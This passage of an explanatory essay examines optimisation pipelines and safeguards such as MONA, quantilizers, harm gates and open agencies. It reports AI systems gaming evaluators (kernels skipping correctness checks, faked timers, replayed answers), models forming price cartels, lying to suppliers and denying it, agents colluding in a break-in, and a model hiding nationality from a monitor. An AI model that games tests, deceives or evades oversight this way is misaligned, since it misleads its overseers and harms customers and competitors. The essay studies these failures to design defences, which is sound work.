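ER 2 proposes, scores and selects, and the movement model and the robot together are the executor. The menu is the set of tools a developer declares. In a demonstration with Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, the tools included navigation and arm movement, and Spot fetched a snack. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, write that the model can also call Google Search or any other function the user defines. A developer could presumably declare a function that pays invoices, which would bring the robot much closer to the warehouse's executor. The menus in these demonstrations are short because developers declared few tools, and the planner would accept longer ones.

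The planner is better at identifying single events than at estimating how far a task has progressed. In Google's tests, ER 2 identified the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 per cent accuracy. It was right 57.4 per cent of the time when sorting video frames into five bands of progress, from just begun to nearly finished. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time, so the estimates are useful, but a system that relies on them will sometimes repeat a finished step or leave a task half done.

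Planners can also exceed the limits of the machine they control. *ARC* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in which models had to combine the limits of a particular robot's body with physics and camera images. Every leading model in the study, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, broke the constraints at least 30 per cent of the time. All of those models date from 2025. Hansen and Xu report that, in the company's tests of its own product, ER 2 followed safety instructions better than other leading models, and that it stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed when the area was clear.

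The robots offer little support for the third premise. They choose among driving, grasping and placing, and no way of scoring those actions seems likely to lead to a catastrophe. At present, the most they could do is hurt somebody nearby or break things.

### A search through programs

A search over computer programs has far more candidates to choose from. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses language models to write code, runs the code, scores it and builds on the programs that score well. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied it to 67 mathematical problems.

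One example task is to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible without forming a triangle or a loop of four lines. A person supplies the scorer, a short program called the evaluator, which counts the lines and subtracts a penalty for each forbidden shape. The proposer is a language model that receives some of the better programs so far and writes altered versions of them. The selector keeps the higher-scoring versions for the next round. The executor is only a computer that runs the programs, and mathematicians receive the final result.

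For most problems, the programs searched for a good network instead of drawing one directly. Each search had a fixed time limit, perhaps 100 seconds, and started from the best network that earlier programs had found. One slow request to a language model could therefore set off a search through millions of candidates.

The system matched the best known results in most cases and improved on several. For example, a Kakeya set is a set of points in a grid that contains a line in every direction, where a line that leaves one side of the grid comes back in on the opposite side. Mathematicians want the smallest such set. For a three-dimensional grid with $p$ points along each edge, where $p$ is a prime number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set with at most

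$$\tfrac{1}{4}p^3 + \tfrac{7}{8}p^2 - \tfrac{1}{8}$$

points. For $p = 13$ that is 697 of the grid's 2,197 points. The two leading terms were already known, so the improvement is slight, but it is a genuine one. Georgiev and colleagues then gave the construction to a second AI system, which proved that it works, and had a third system check that proof formally. This is another case of separate AI parts joined in order, and here the joining made the result more trustworthy.

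*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists scheduling work in data centres and designing hardware circuits among AlphaEvolve's practical uses. The design doesn't depend on one company's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system with the same design, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

The search gives its proposer the best earlier attempts to improve on, which the warehouse system did not do at first. That upgrade would make Turner's objection to optimising for a grader most serious, and the trouble he predicted did appear. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited gaps in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. For example, suppose a solution has to be a curve that never falls below zero, and the evaluator tests a thousand points because it can't test them all. The search may find a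 curve that is above zero at all thousand points but dips below zero between them, and the evaluator will give it an excellent score.

Sometimes the search tended toward trivial, uninteresting solutions that scored well, and the researchers had to design cleverer evaluators to avoid this. Setting up a problem usually took them no more than a few hours, but steering the system well may take much longer. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), subject experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring methods that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A mathematician who wants a curve that stays above zero, for example, often can't list in advance all the other requirements a good curve must meet.

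AlphaEvolve is therefore a success for the pipeline design, for fairly specific reasons. People can write down an almost exact score for the result they want, a bad candidate does no harm while it runs, and experts examine the winning candidate before anyone relies on it. The warehouse has none of these advantages, and its owners would notice a gap in the scorer only if it cost them money.

### A kernel that avoided its own test

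A similar search went wrong in public in February 2025. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels, which are small programs that each perform one operation on a graphics processor, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. AI models spend most of their computing time on such operations. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported the company's claim that some of the system's kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions.

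Sakana AI's "AI CUDA Engineer" had much the same parts as AlphaEvolve. Language models proposed kernels, evaluation code checked that each gave correct answers and measured its speed, an evolutionary search kept the fast ones, and a graphics processor ran them. Someone outside the company then examined the kernels and found that some of the speedups were not real. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), Sakana AI admitted that the search had sometimes exploited a memory flaw in the test program to skip the check for correct answers.

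A search for speed would readily lead to this exploit, because multiplying two large tables takes a certain minimum of time and a kernel that skips part of the multiplication can finish sooner. If the test doesn't detect the omission, that kernel beats every one that does the full multiplication, and the selector passes it to the next round as an example for others. No part has to intend to cheat, since a simple mistake that slipped through the test would win in the same way. However, the proposers included reasoning models trained to solve hard tasks, so it remains possible that a model wrote the exploit because it expected the exploit to score well.

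*Kernel Contracts* (2026) describes a later, more careful study of the problem by Sakana AI's researchers, who found that kernels achieved false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times by exploiting loopholes in a common benchmark. Some kernels contained ready-made outputs for particular inputs. If a test always uses the same ten inputs, a kernel can pass quickly by storing the ten answers and looking them up, but it would give customers wrong answers on other inputs.

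The problem persists with more recent models. *SOL-ExecBench* (March 2026), a benchmark for kernels, rejected 589 submissions by AI agents, or 14.5 per cent of the total, for gaming the evaluation. The most common trick, found in 259 cases, was to calculate at lower precision than the task required and convert the answer back at the end. In 134 cases the code replaced the function that measures time, so the reported times were too low. In 67 cases it saved the correct answers during the correctness test and replayed them during the timed run. The true share may be higher, because these figures include only the tricks that the benchmark's checks detected.

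Researchers can estimate how much of an improvement is real by withholding some tasks from the search. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* does this across thousands of runs with three leading models. If a program improves on the tasks the agent can test itself against but not on the withheld ones, the agent has raised the program's score with little real improvement.

The kernels confirm one part of the argument about the third premise, that a long search with an imperfect scorer finds the scorer's weak points. They also support the view that such errors mostly waste money, since the only consequence was that Sakana AI had to withdraw a claim. The damage would have been greater if the kernels had been used in software people relied on before anyone examined them.

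### Programs that set prices

Neither seller of the book about flies wanted the price their two rules produced, but pricing programs that learn from experience can raise prices in a way their owners want.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs compete in a simulated market. Each program's proposer was a list of possible prices. Its scorer was a running estimate of the profit each price would lead to, its selector usually took the price with the highest estimate, and its executor posted the chosen price. The programs reached collusive prices, above the level competition would produce, although nobody had told them to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish and colleagues found that language models can do the same.

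Sellers can keep prices high without communicating. Suppose two sellers each pay 1 dollar for a drink, and 100 customers a day buy from whoever is cheaper or divide equally if the prices match. At 2 dollars, each seller earns 50 dollars a day. A seller who cuts the price to 1.90 gets all the customers and earns 90 dollars that day. If the rival matches the cut the next day, both earn 45 dollars a day from then on. After nine days, the seller who cut the price has earned 450 dollars, the same as if the price had stayed at 2 dollars. From the tenth day, that seller's total is lower than it would have been without the cut. A program that estimates profit over a long enough period can learn this from its own records and leave the price at 2 dollars.

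Each program is scored on its owner's profit, so these are not quite harmless parts without goals, but none of them has a goal of colluding. The high price depends on how the programs respond to each other, so testing one program against a rival with a fixed price would not reveal it. This example fits the argument better than the book about flies because customers pay the higher price, whereas the book's price was so absurd that it could have harmed hardly anybody.

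### Models that run a vending machine

The best-known tests that score models in dollars come from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the Andon Labs test of the same name, in which a language model runs a simulated vending machine for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to exploit it. The score is averaged over five such years. In a second version, the Arena, several models run competing machines.

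Vending-Bench tests a single model that has been told to make as much money as possible. The model proposes actions, judges them and picks one, which a set of simulated tools then carries out. The benchmark can show what a capable system does when money is the target, which bears on the third premise, but it can't show whether four harmless products without goals would do the same once somebody joined them.

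In the Arena in February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel that raised bottled water to 3 dollars, according to Futurism. It also directed competitors to expensive suppliers and denied doing so months later in simulated time. When rivals urgently needed stock, it sold them chocolate bars at a considerable markup. In the single-machine version, Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported an average balance of 8,017.59 dollars for the same model, compared with the previous record of 5,478.16.

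Opus 4.7 was deceptive too, but Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less often, and that the company had found no instance of the deception it had seen in earlier models. A later Anthropic model, Fable 5, was deceptive again. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how it falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price, and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

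In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 compete on a simulated San Francisco street. The models could email one another under pseudonyms. Each bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, as TechCrunch recounts in a passage quoted by Reece (2026). Undercutting the others could greatly increase profit. If 300 customers each buy one bottle and divide equally among three sellers charging $2.15, each seller makes a profit of $65. A seller that charges $2.14 and gets all 300 customers makes $192.

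Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That figure comes from a competition, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier records for a single machine.

The Anthropic models behaved quite differently despite receiving much the same instruction and tools, so the goal of making money did not alone determine their conduct. Training had given Opus 4.8 some restraint that the others lacked. The warehouse has no component that could provide such restraint, because its scorer outputs dollar figures and its selector uses only those figures. A lie to a supplier therefore scores well if the scorer predicts that the supplier will believe it and never find out.

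Honesty probably costs money in a simulation with weak enforcement, but part of Opus 4.8's lower balance may reflect ability, because the model also did worse on a separate test, Blueprint-Bench 2. The consequences were imaginary, and according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, the models knew that they were in a simulation and competing against other models, much as people know that they are playing Monopoly. Andon Labs' co-founder doubted this comparison because it is less clear that a model reliably tells a game from reality in a way that restrains what it does.

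By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms (*Safety Report August 2025*, Andon Labs, 2025). AI agents decided what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use, and customers could send them requests. When an agent needed a machine filled, it asked Andon Labs, whose staff did the work for a fee. The physical work was therefore done by a person, who could refuse an odd order.

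### Agents that joined forces

The most serious incident of 2026 so far was the July break-in at Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that investigated it, found that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had worked together on the break-in, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. OpenAI had trained these agents to pursue difficult tasks, so the incident is evidence of what a group of capable agents can do together, and people who build pipelines should take it seriously for that reason. It is much weaker evidence that parts without goals can become dangerous once somebody joins them. The robot arm with its photograph is better evidence for that claim, even though it only moved cups and boxes.

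## Ways to make the combined system safer

To keep its pipeline without poisoning the river, a firm could change what the proposer may list, what the scorer counts, how the selector chooses or what the executor accepts. Nearly all of these changes cost the firm money, and the firm itself decides whether to make them.

### A menu for the proposer

The simplest safeguard is a list of permitted actions. The firm might allow the system to set prices within a range, move pallets and order from approved suppliers. Ordinary code would then discard any plan with a step that isn't on the list. This works better than a list of forbidden actions, which covers only what someone thought to forbid. For example, a rule against draining coolant wouldn't protect the gas alarm.

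In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) give two examples of limiting an AI's actions. An AI that manages a data centre's workload could act freely within a safe range of settings, and an AI that uses a computer could be unable to delete a file completely. They consider such limits sensible where people understand the environment and know which actions are risky, and where there are few ways to reach any particular result. Elsewhere, there are usually many ways to do the same thing, so a program that can't delete a file may still be able to overwrite it with blanks.

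A menu also keeps the firm from using profitable plans that aren't on it. Bengio and colleagues mention the related ideas of limiting an AI's knowledge to one field and letting it plan only a short way ahead. Both make the AI less useful in much the same way.

Even a strict menu doesn't rule out harm, because permitted actions can be harmful in the wrong circumstances or in combination. Plan 1,650, for example, uses only permitted price changes, but it raises prices for the customers who can't easily leave. Fifty permitted actions allow about 98 quadrillion ten-step plans, far too many for anyone to review. A menu protects best when each item is as specific as a chess move, because a broad item such as "send an email" also permits emails containing bribes or threats.

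### Charging for side effects

The firm could instead leave the proposer alone and make the scorer subtract something for each change a plan causes outside the firm's business:

$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}[\text{dollars}] - \lambda \times \mathbb{E}[\text{impact}]$$

Impact here measures how different the world would be if the robots carried out the plan than if they did nothing. It might add up changes in the river, the neighbours' health and many other things. The number $\lambda$ is the price in dollars of one unit of impact.

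The result depends on that price. The table below uses the earlier dollar forecasts and invented impact figures. The coolant plan has a large impact because it changes a whole river. The gas alarm plan has a small impact because it changes very little outside the building, even though it will probably kill somebody.

| Plan | Dollars | Impact | Score at λ = 1,000 | λ = 10,000 | λ = 19,000 | λ = 25,000 |
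|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lease out the empty bay | 41,000 | 2 | 39,000 | 21,000 | 3,000 | −9,000 |
| Raise captive customers' prices | 63,000 | 10 | 53,000 | −37,000 | −127,000 | −187,000 |
| Disconnect the gas alarm | 96,000 | 5 | 91,000 | 46,000 | 1,000 | −29,000 |
| Drain the coolant | 118,000 | 80 | 38,000 | −682,000 | −1,402,000 | −1,882,000 |

A low price is enough to save the river, but then the selector disconnects the alarm. Above 20,500 dollars a unit, every plan loses money and the warehouse does nothing. The selector chooses the empty-bay plan only when the price is between about 18,300 and 20,500 dollars, and the firm couldn't find that range without already knowing which plan it should prefer.

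The firm could fix this example by giving deaths a much larger weight. But then somebody has to decide how much each kind of change matters, and a general penalty was meant to avoid listing everything people care about. A general penalty also penalizes good changes, so a plan that happened to prevent a flood upstream would lose points for it. And "doing nothing" is hard to use as a baseline in a building full of old coolant, which may leak if the robots leave it where it is.

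### Scoring by approval

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed scoring actions by a person's judgement of them instead of by their outcomes. The scorer would predict how highly an overseer, such as the warehouse manager, would rate each plan if she considered it at length. The selector would then choose the plan with the highest predicted rating. Christiano called such systems approval-directed agents.

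The manager doesn't have to write down everything she cares about, because she can object to the river or the alarm when she sees the plan. Her mistakes may also do less damage than a mistake in a fixed goal. If she rates plans carelessly because she is tired, the warehouse will probably run carelessly, but the system won't pursue a slightly wrong target with great skill. However, the system will pass over an excellent plan if she can't see why it is excellent.

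The selector still takes an argmax, though, so it now searches for whatever she would rate most highly. If the proposer describes whole plans in its own words, the most persuasively written one may win, for the same reason that "discharge spent coolant through the existing outfall" did well earlier. Rating small actions one at a time leaves less room for persuasion, but the ratings must then account for what each action leads to, or the system will never do anything that takes more than a day.

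### Approval without later rewards

Farquhar and colleagues' method, MONA (short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), deals with that last problem during training. Ordinary training by trial and error credits an action with the rewards that come after it as well as with its own. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward, $r^I$, plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later, $r^A$:

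$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

The overseer makes that estimate without seeing what the action led to.

In the earlier three-day project, the program buys a pump, gets a hose and empties the coolant into the river. If the pump costs 500 dollars, the hose costs 100 and the dumping gains 118,000, ordinary training credits the pump purchase with the net gain of 117,400. Under MONA, the purchase earns minus 500 plus whatever the manager thinks a pump is worth. If she sees no use for one, training gives the program no incentive to buy it, even if she suspects nothing about the river.

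Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three small environments designed so that a program could earn more reward by cheating over several steps. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended only on whether they were valid and correct, not on whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but solved the problems better, even though both models received the same feedback at each step.

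In the second environment, the same language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the rewritten text alone. Another model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the first model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its rewrites. For a Welsh woman with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it wrote that her debt-to-income ratio was very low. For an otherwise identical English woman, it wrote that she had very little disposable income. When the researchers changed the nationalities in the applications, the ordinarily trained model's decisions got much worse, while the MONA model's were unaffected. The MONA model reached roughly the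 best score possible without using nationality.

The penalty probably didn't cause the hiding. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid the information. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The third environment was a simple grid in which a program earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. A program that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera and then pushed both boxes in for two points, but the MONA program didn't. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates noisier, the program had to look further ahead to do the job, but it could still succeed without cheating within a certain range of planning distances.

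MONA's benefit disappears if the overseer's estimate depends on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based the first step's approval on the loan decision that a fixed copy of the model then made, the hidden nationality information returned. A supplier would make much the same mistake by retraining the warehouse's scorer on what each approved plan later earned.

They also describe a case similar to the warehouse example. An agent learns to make money by emailing ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If its developers then penalize the agent in ordinary training for setting off the scanner, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. MONA removes this incentive because compressing the code wouldn't look any more useful to the overseer.

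MONA does not prevent harm that takes only one step. If a pump is already in the building, draining the coolant is a single action with an immediate gain, and the manager has to recognise it as bad. The program also still has an incentive to make her think well of its current action. And an overseer won't reward good actions whose value she can't see. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be excellent. A program trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't recommend MONA for today's systems and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

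It is also unclear how much MONA helps when someone else's program carries out the later steps. Farquhar and colleagues built an auction game in which they expected two ordinarily trained agents to learn to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried some signals, such as an opening bid of 0.0001 to announce a high limit, but they never settled into collusion, so the game couldn't show whether MONA would have prevented it.

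### Choosing at random among good plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed replacing the selector that takes the best action with a quantiliser, which picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of a trusted distribution. This distribution could be the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her idea with the example of an AI that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

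In the warehouse, the proposer's list could serve as the distribution. With $q$ at 1 per cent, the selector would sort the four thousand plans by their dollar forecasts and pick one of the top forty at random:

```
best_plan = random.choice(sorted(plans, key=dollars)[-40:])
```

If the coolant and gas alarm plans are the only harmful ones on the list, the chance of harm falls from certainty to two in forty.

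The general guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. Let $D(a)$ be the probability of plan $a$ under the trusted distribution and $h(a)$ the harm it does, which is never below zero. The quantiliser keeps the highest-scoring plans until their probabilities add up to $q$ (splitting the last plan if necessary) and drops the rest. The remaining probabilities then have to add up to 1, so the quantiliser divides each of them by $q$. A dropped plan has probability zero. If $Q(a)$ is the quantiliser's probability of choosing plan $a$, it follows that $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$ for every plan, and so

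$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h] = \sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,h(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[h]$$

The expected harm is at most $1/q$ times what it would be if the firm simply picked a plan from the trusted distribution. To get a statement about chances, let $h$ be 1 for a harmful plan and 0 for a harmless one. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and $q$ is 1 per cent, the chance of harm is at most

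$$\frac{0.0001}{0.01} = 0.01$$

or 1 per cent. It is exactly 1 per cent if every harmful action scores in the top hundredth.

The improvement over argmax can be very large. In the earlier example with two bell curves, a selector with 100 million options picked a harmful one more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A quantiliser with $q$ at 1 per cent would do so about 0.12 per cent of the time, however long the list. But its choices would earn 3.7 million dollars on average, compared with about 6.7 million for the best harmless action among 100 million options.

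Choosing at random reduces the risk from hidden harm concentrated in a single plan. Some other methods subtract points from unusual plans and then take the highest total, but *When to use quantilization* points out that these still tend to settle on one plan, which might contain all the hidden harm. If a plan has a one-in-a-million chance under the trusted distribution and does a million dollars of damage, it adds only one dollar to the average harm, but a selector that always chose it would do the full damage every time. A commenter in *Explained simply quantilizers* explains that Taylor proved quantilization is the best strategy when all anyone knows about the harm is its average under the trusted distribution.

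Most of the difficulty is in finding a trustworthy distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests asking a language model to write what a good person would do about the task, but the model might imitate someone who only thinks he is good. Lowering $q$ gives more impressive answers, but it also makes the model more likely to imitate stranger writers, possibly including a deceptive AI that pretends to be a brilliant human. A lower $q$ also takes more compute, since at 1 per cent the model has to write about a hundred answers for each one used.

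The warehouse's proposer has no such guarantee. If the top fifty plans are all harmful, as in the earlier example of the manager's review, a random choice among the top forty always picks a harmful plan. The bound allows this because 1.25 per cent of the list is harmful, and a hundred times that is more than 100 per cent.

The proof also assumes that the effects the scorer leaves out can only be harmful. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely plans, one of which does 10 million dollars of unrecorded good and another 10 million dollars of unrecorded damage. These effects cancel on average, so the trusted distribution looks harmless. But if the damaging plan has the highest score, a quantiliser with $q$ at 1 per cent picks it every time. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proved that when the unrecorded effects can be arbitrarily good or bad,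 only plain imitation of the trusted distribution has any guarantee.

Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward when the real aim was to travel, and the program that maximised points leaned forward and fell over. The quantilisers, which learned from recordings of people playing (3,835 for the robot), beat the maximising program on all three tasks. The quantiliser with $q$ at 1 per cent also did much better with the robot than a program that simply imitated the people, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation with a car between two hills and with a pinball game. Pinball was the only task where the theory gave a guarantee, and the quantilisers may have done worse there because they were only approximations.

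The guarantee gets weaker when the pipeline runs every morning. If the days are independent, a 1 per cent chance of harm each day becomes a 97 per cent chance of at least one harmful action in a year. The trusted distribution has a one in 10,000 chance of harm each day, which becomes 3.6 per cent over a year.

A quantiliser limits harm less tightly when the harm takes several steps, because the factor of $1/q$ applies again at each step. Suppose that under the trusted distribution the firm has a one in a hundred chance each day of buying a pump, the same chance of buying a hose, and the same chance of emptying a tank into the river. The chance of all three on successive mornings is one in a million. But if each action is in the top 1 per cent of plans on its day, a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ that chooses afresh every morning will certainly do all three. It can therefore make a three-step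 harm up to $(1/q)^3$, or a million, times as likely, compared with a hundred times for a single step.

The firm could apply the method once, to plans for the whole year, which would bring the limit for this project back to one in 10,000. But it would then need a trusted distribution over entire years of business, including how to respond to unexpected events, and it is hard to see where the firm would get one.

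### A gate before the robots

The executor could refuse plans that look dangerous. Bengio and colleagues propose using their goal-free predictor, Scientist AI, as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an action goes ahead, the predictor estimates the probability of various harms, and the system blocks the action if the risk is higher than people have decided to tolerate:

$$\text{allow } a \text{ only if } P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) < t$$

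where $D$ is the data about the situation and $t$ is the limit. For the warehouse, $t$ might be a one in 10,000 chance that somebody dies or falls seriously ill.

Unlike a side-effect penalty, a gate blocks any plan whose risk of harm exceeds a set limit, however much the plan would earn. If the coolant plan has a 30 per cent chance of making somebody ill, the gate blocks it whether it would earn 118,000 dollars or 118 million. The firm has to say which harms count, but it doesn't have to price every change in the world. The limit can't be zero, because every lorry that leaves the warehouse has a small chance of killing somebody. A strict limit will also block useful plans merely because their risks are hard to estimate.

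The gate has the same weakness as the manager, since the selector responds to each refusal by submitting the next plan on the list. If the top fifty plans are all harmful, a gate that misses 1 per cent of harmful plans lets one through about 40 per cent of the time, assuming its misses are independent. The manager, who missed 5 per cent, let one through 92 per cent of the time. If the supplier trains the proposer on which plans got past the gate, the proposer will learn to write plans whose harm the gate underestimates.

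Using both the gate and the manager is much better than using either alone, provided they make different mistakes. If their misses are independent, only one harmful plan in 2,000 gets past both, and the chance that at least one of the fifty does so falls to about 2.5 per cent. If the manager misses everything that the gate misses, the chance stays at 40 per cent. The gate could also pass plans with a negligible risk, block those with a high one and send her only the uncertain ones, so that she reads a few plans carefully instead of approving hundreds.

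A gate made from a capable AI could also collude with the proposer by reporting low risks for the proposer's plans. One critic of the Scientist AI proposal argued that part of it fails if AI systems collude.

### Drexler's case for separate parts

K. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, thinks that dividing the work among separate systems makes AI manageable. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes AI as a range of services that perform tasks, whereas studies of superintelligence usually imagine a single mind that pursues its own goals. He later applied the idea to language models in *The Open Agency Model*. An "open agency" works more like a well-run organisation than a person. Several AI models propose plans, other models criticise them, people guide the choice, and separate systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps with a schedule and a budget.

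An open agency resembles the warehouse system, but the warehouse has one proposer, one scorer that counts only money, an executor that does whatever it receives, and nobody who decides. An open agency in the same building might use three proposers from different suppliers. One critic would forecast dollars, as before, and separate critics would look for broken laws, injuries, and damage to the river. The manager would read the best few plans and the objections to them. The robots would then get a task such as replacing the coolant in tank 4 by Thursday for no more than 3,000 dollars, and a separate system would check whether the old coolant had reached the contractor.

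Separating planning, scoring and acting can make the system much easier to inspect and correct than a single AI that does everything. A single AI might keep its plans hidden, but here the proposer has to output each plan in a form that other systems can use and people can often read. Drexler suggests that a badly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. The proposer receives its goal as part of a request, so it has no particular reason to resist when somebody changes the goal. If one critic proves unreliable, the firm can replace it without rebuilding the rest. The parts also check each other, so none of them has to be perfect.

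The argument also doesn't require weak parts. Nate Soares, replying to Drexler, expected a division into services to fail in one of two ways. Either the services would miss the core of intelligence and so be irrelevant, or one of them would be intelligent enough to bring back the problem of making an AI safe. Drexler says models of any capability could fill the separate roles. This answers the first objection but not the second, because a highly capable proposer might have goals of its own, contrary to the fifth premise.

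Drexler's answer to that danger is for designers to make AI systems different from each other on purpose. Even among people, a large conspiracy is hard to keep together because somebody may defect. He argues that diversity among AI systems "can almost guarantee failures of AI-to-AI alignment", meaning that the systems wouldn't manage to cooperate against people.

The critics can also fail together without colluding. Suppose each of five critics misses 20 per cent of harmful plans, and one objection is enough to reject a plan. If their errors are independent, all five will miss about one harmful plan in 3,000. With fifty harmful plans at the top of the list, the chance that at least one gets through is about 1.6 per cent. Now suppose that all five critics always miss 2 per cent of harmful plans, perhaps because those plans involve a solvent that was described as safe in every critic's training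 data. The chance rises to about 64 per cent, and adding more critics with the same gap would barely reduce it. The search makes this worse, because a selector that keeps going until no critic objects will tend to find the plans that all of them misjudge.

Shared errors are probably common because language models from different companies learn from overlapping text. Drexler has also argued that language models can readily play diverse roles, so a firm may be tempted to rent one model and use it as the proposer and all five critics. The roles would still be nominally separate, but a factual error in the model would affect all of them.

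Adding critics also means rejecting more harmless plans. If five critics each independently reject 10 per cent of harmless plans, together they reject about 41 per cent. One reader of *The Open Agency Model* guessed that running the whole system might take ten to twenty times as much computing hardware, and thought companies would pay for it to avoid ruinous mistakes.

Another reader objected, much as in the pipeline argument, that even if every part is mostly well behaved, the combined system could still be under pressure to do something nobody wants, such as obtaining ever larger budgets. The first reader answered that the system would keep records, and that people would stop using any model they caught deceiving them. The objector replied that he was already assuming honest parts and was worried about the system as a whole. His argument seems stronger, since the warehouse's scorer never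 deceived anyone.

The two readers also disagreed about the role of humans. The objector assumed that humans would decide at each stage, and feared that this would be too slow to stop a hostile AI or to supervise swarms of tiny medical machines. The other reader replied that AI models could judge plans against people's preferences. That solves the speed problem but removes the human manager again, leaving the warehouse system with more critics. Its safety then depends on whether those critics share a mistake.

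Limiting the money and time for each task would help even if the critics failed. A robot with 3,000 dollars and a Thursday deadline can't buy the competitor's land, so one bad decision does limited damage. But it could still drain a tank in one night, well within most deadlines. A long series of small tasks can also add up to a large project if the system uses the same dollar forecast to choose each one. The budget for the whole series therefore matters more than the budget for each task, and a person rather than the scorer has to set it.

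Drexler doesn't claim that the arrangement would protect people from those who decline to use it. He expects dangerous agents to appear, some of them directed by humans, and thinks stopping them may take a degree of human cooperation that is hard to achieve.
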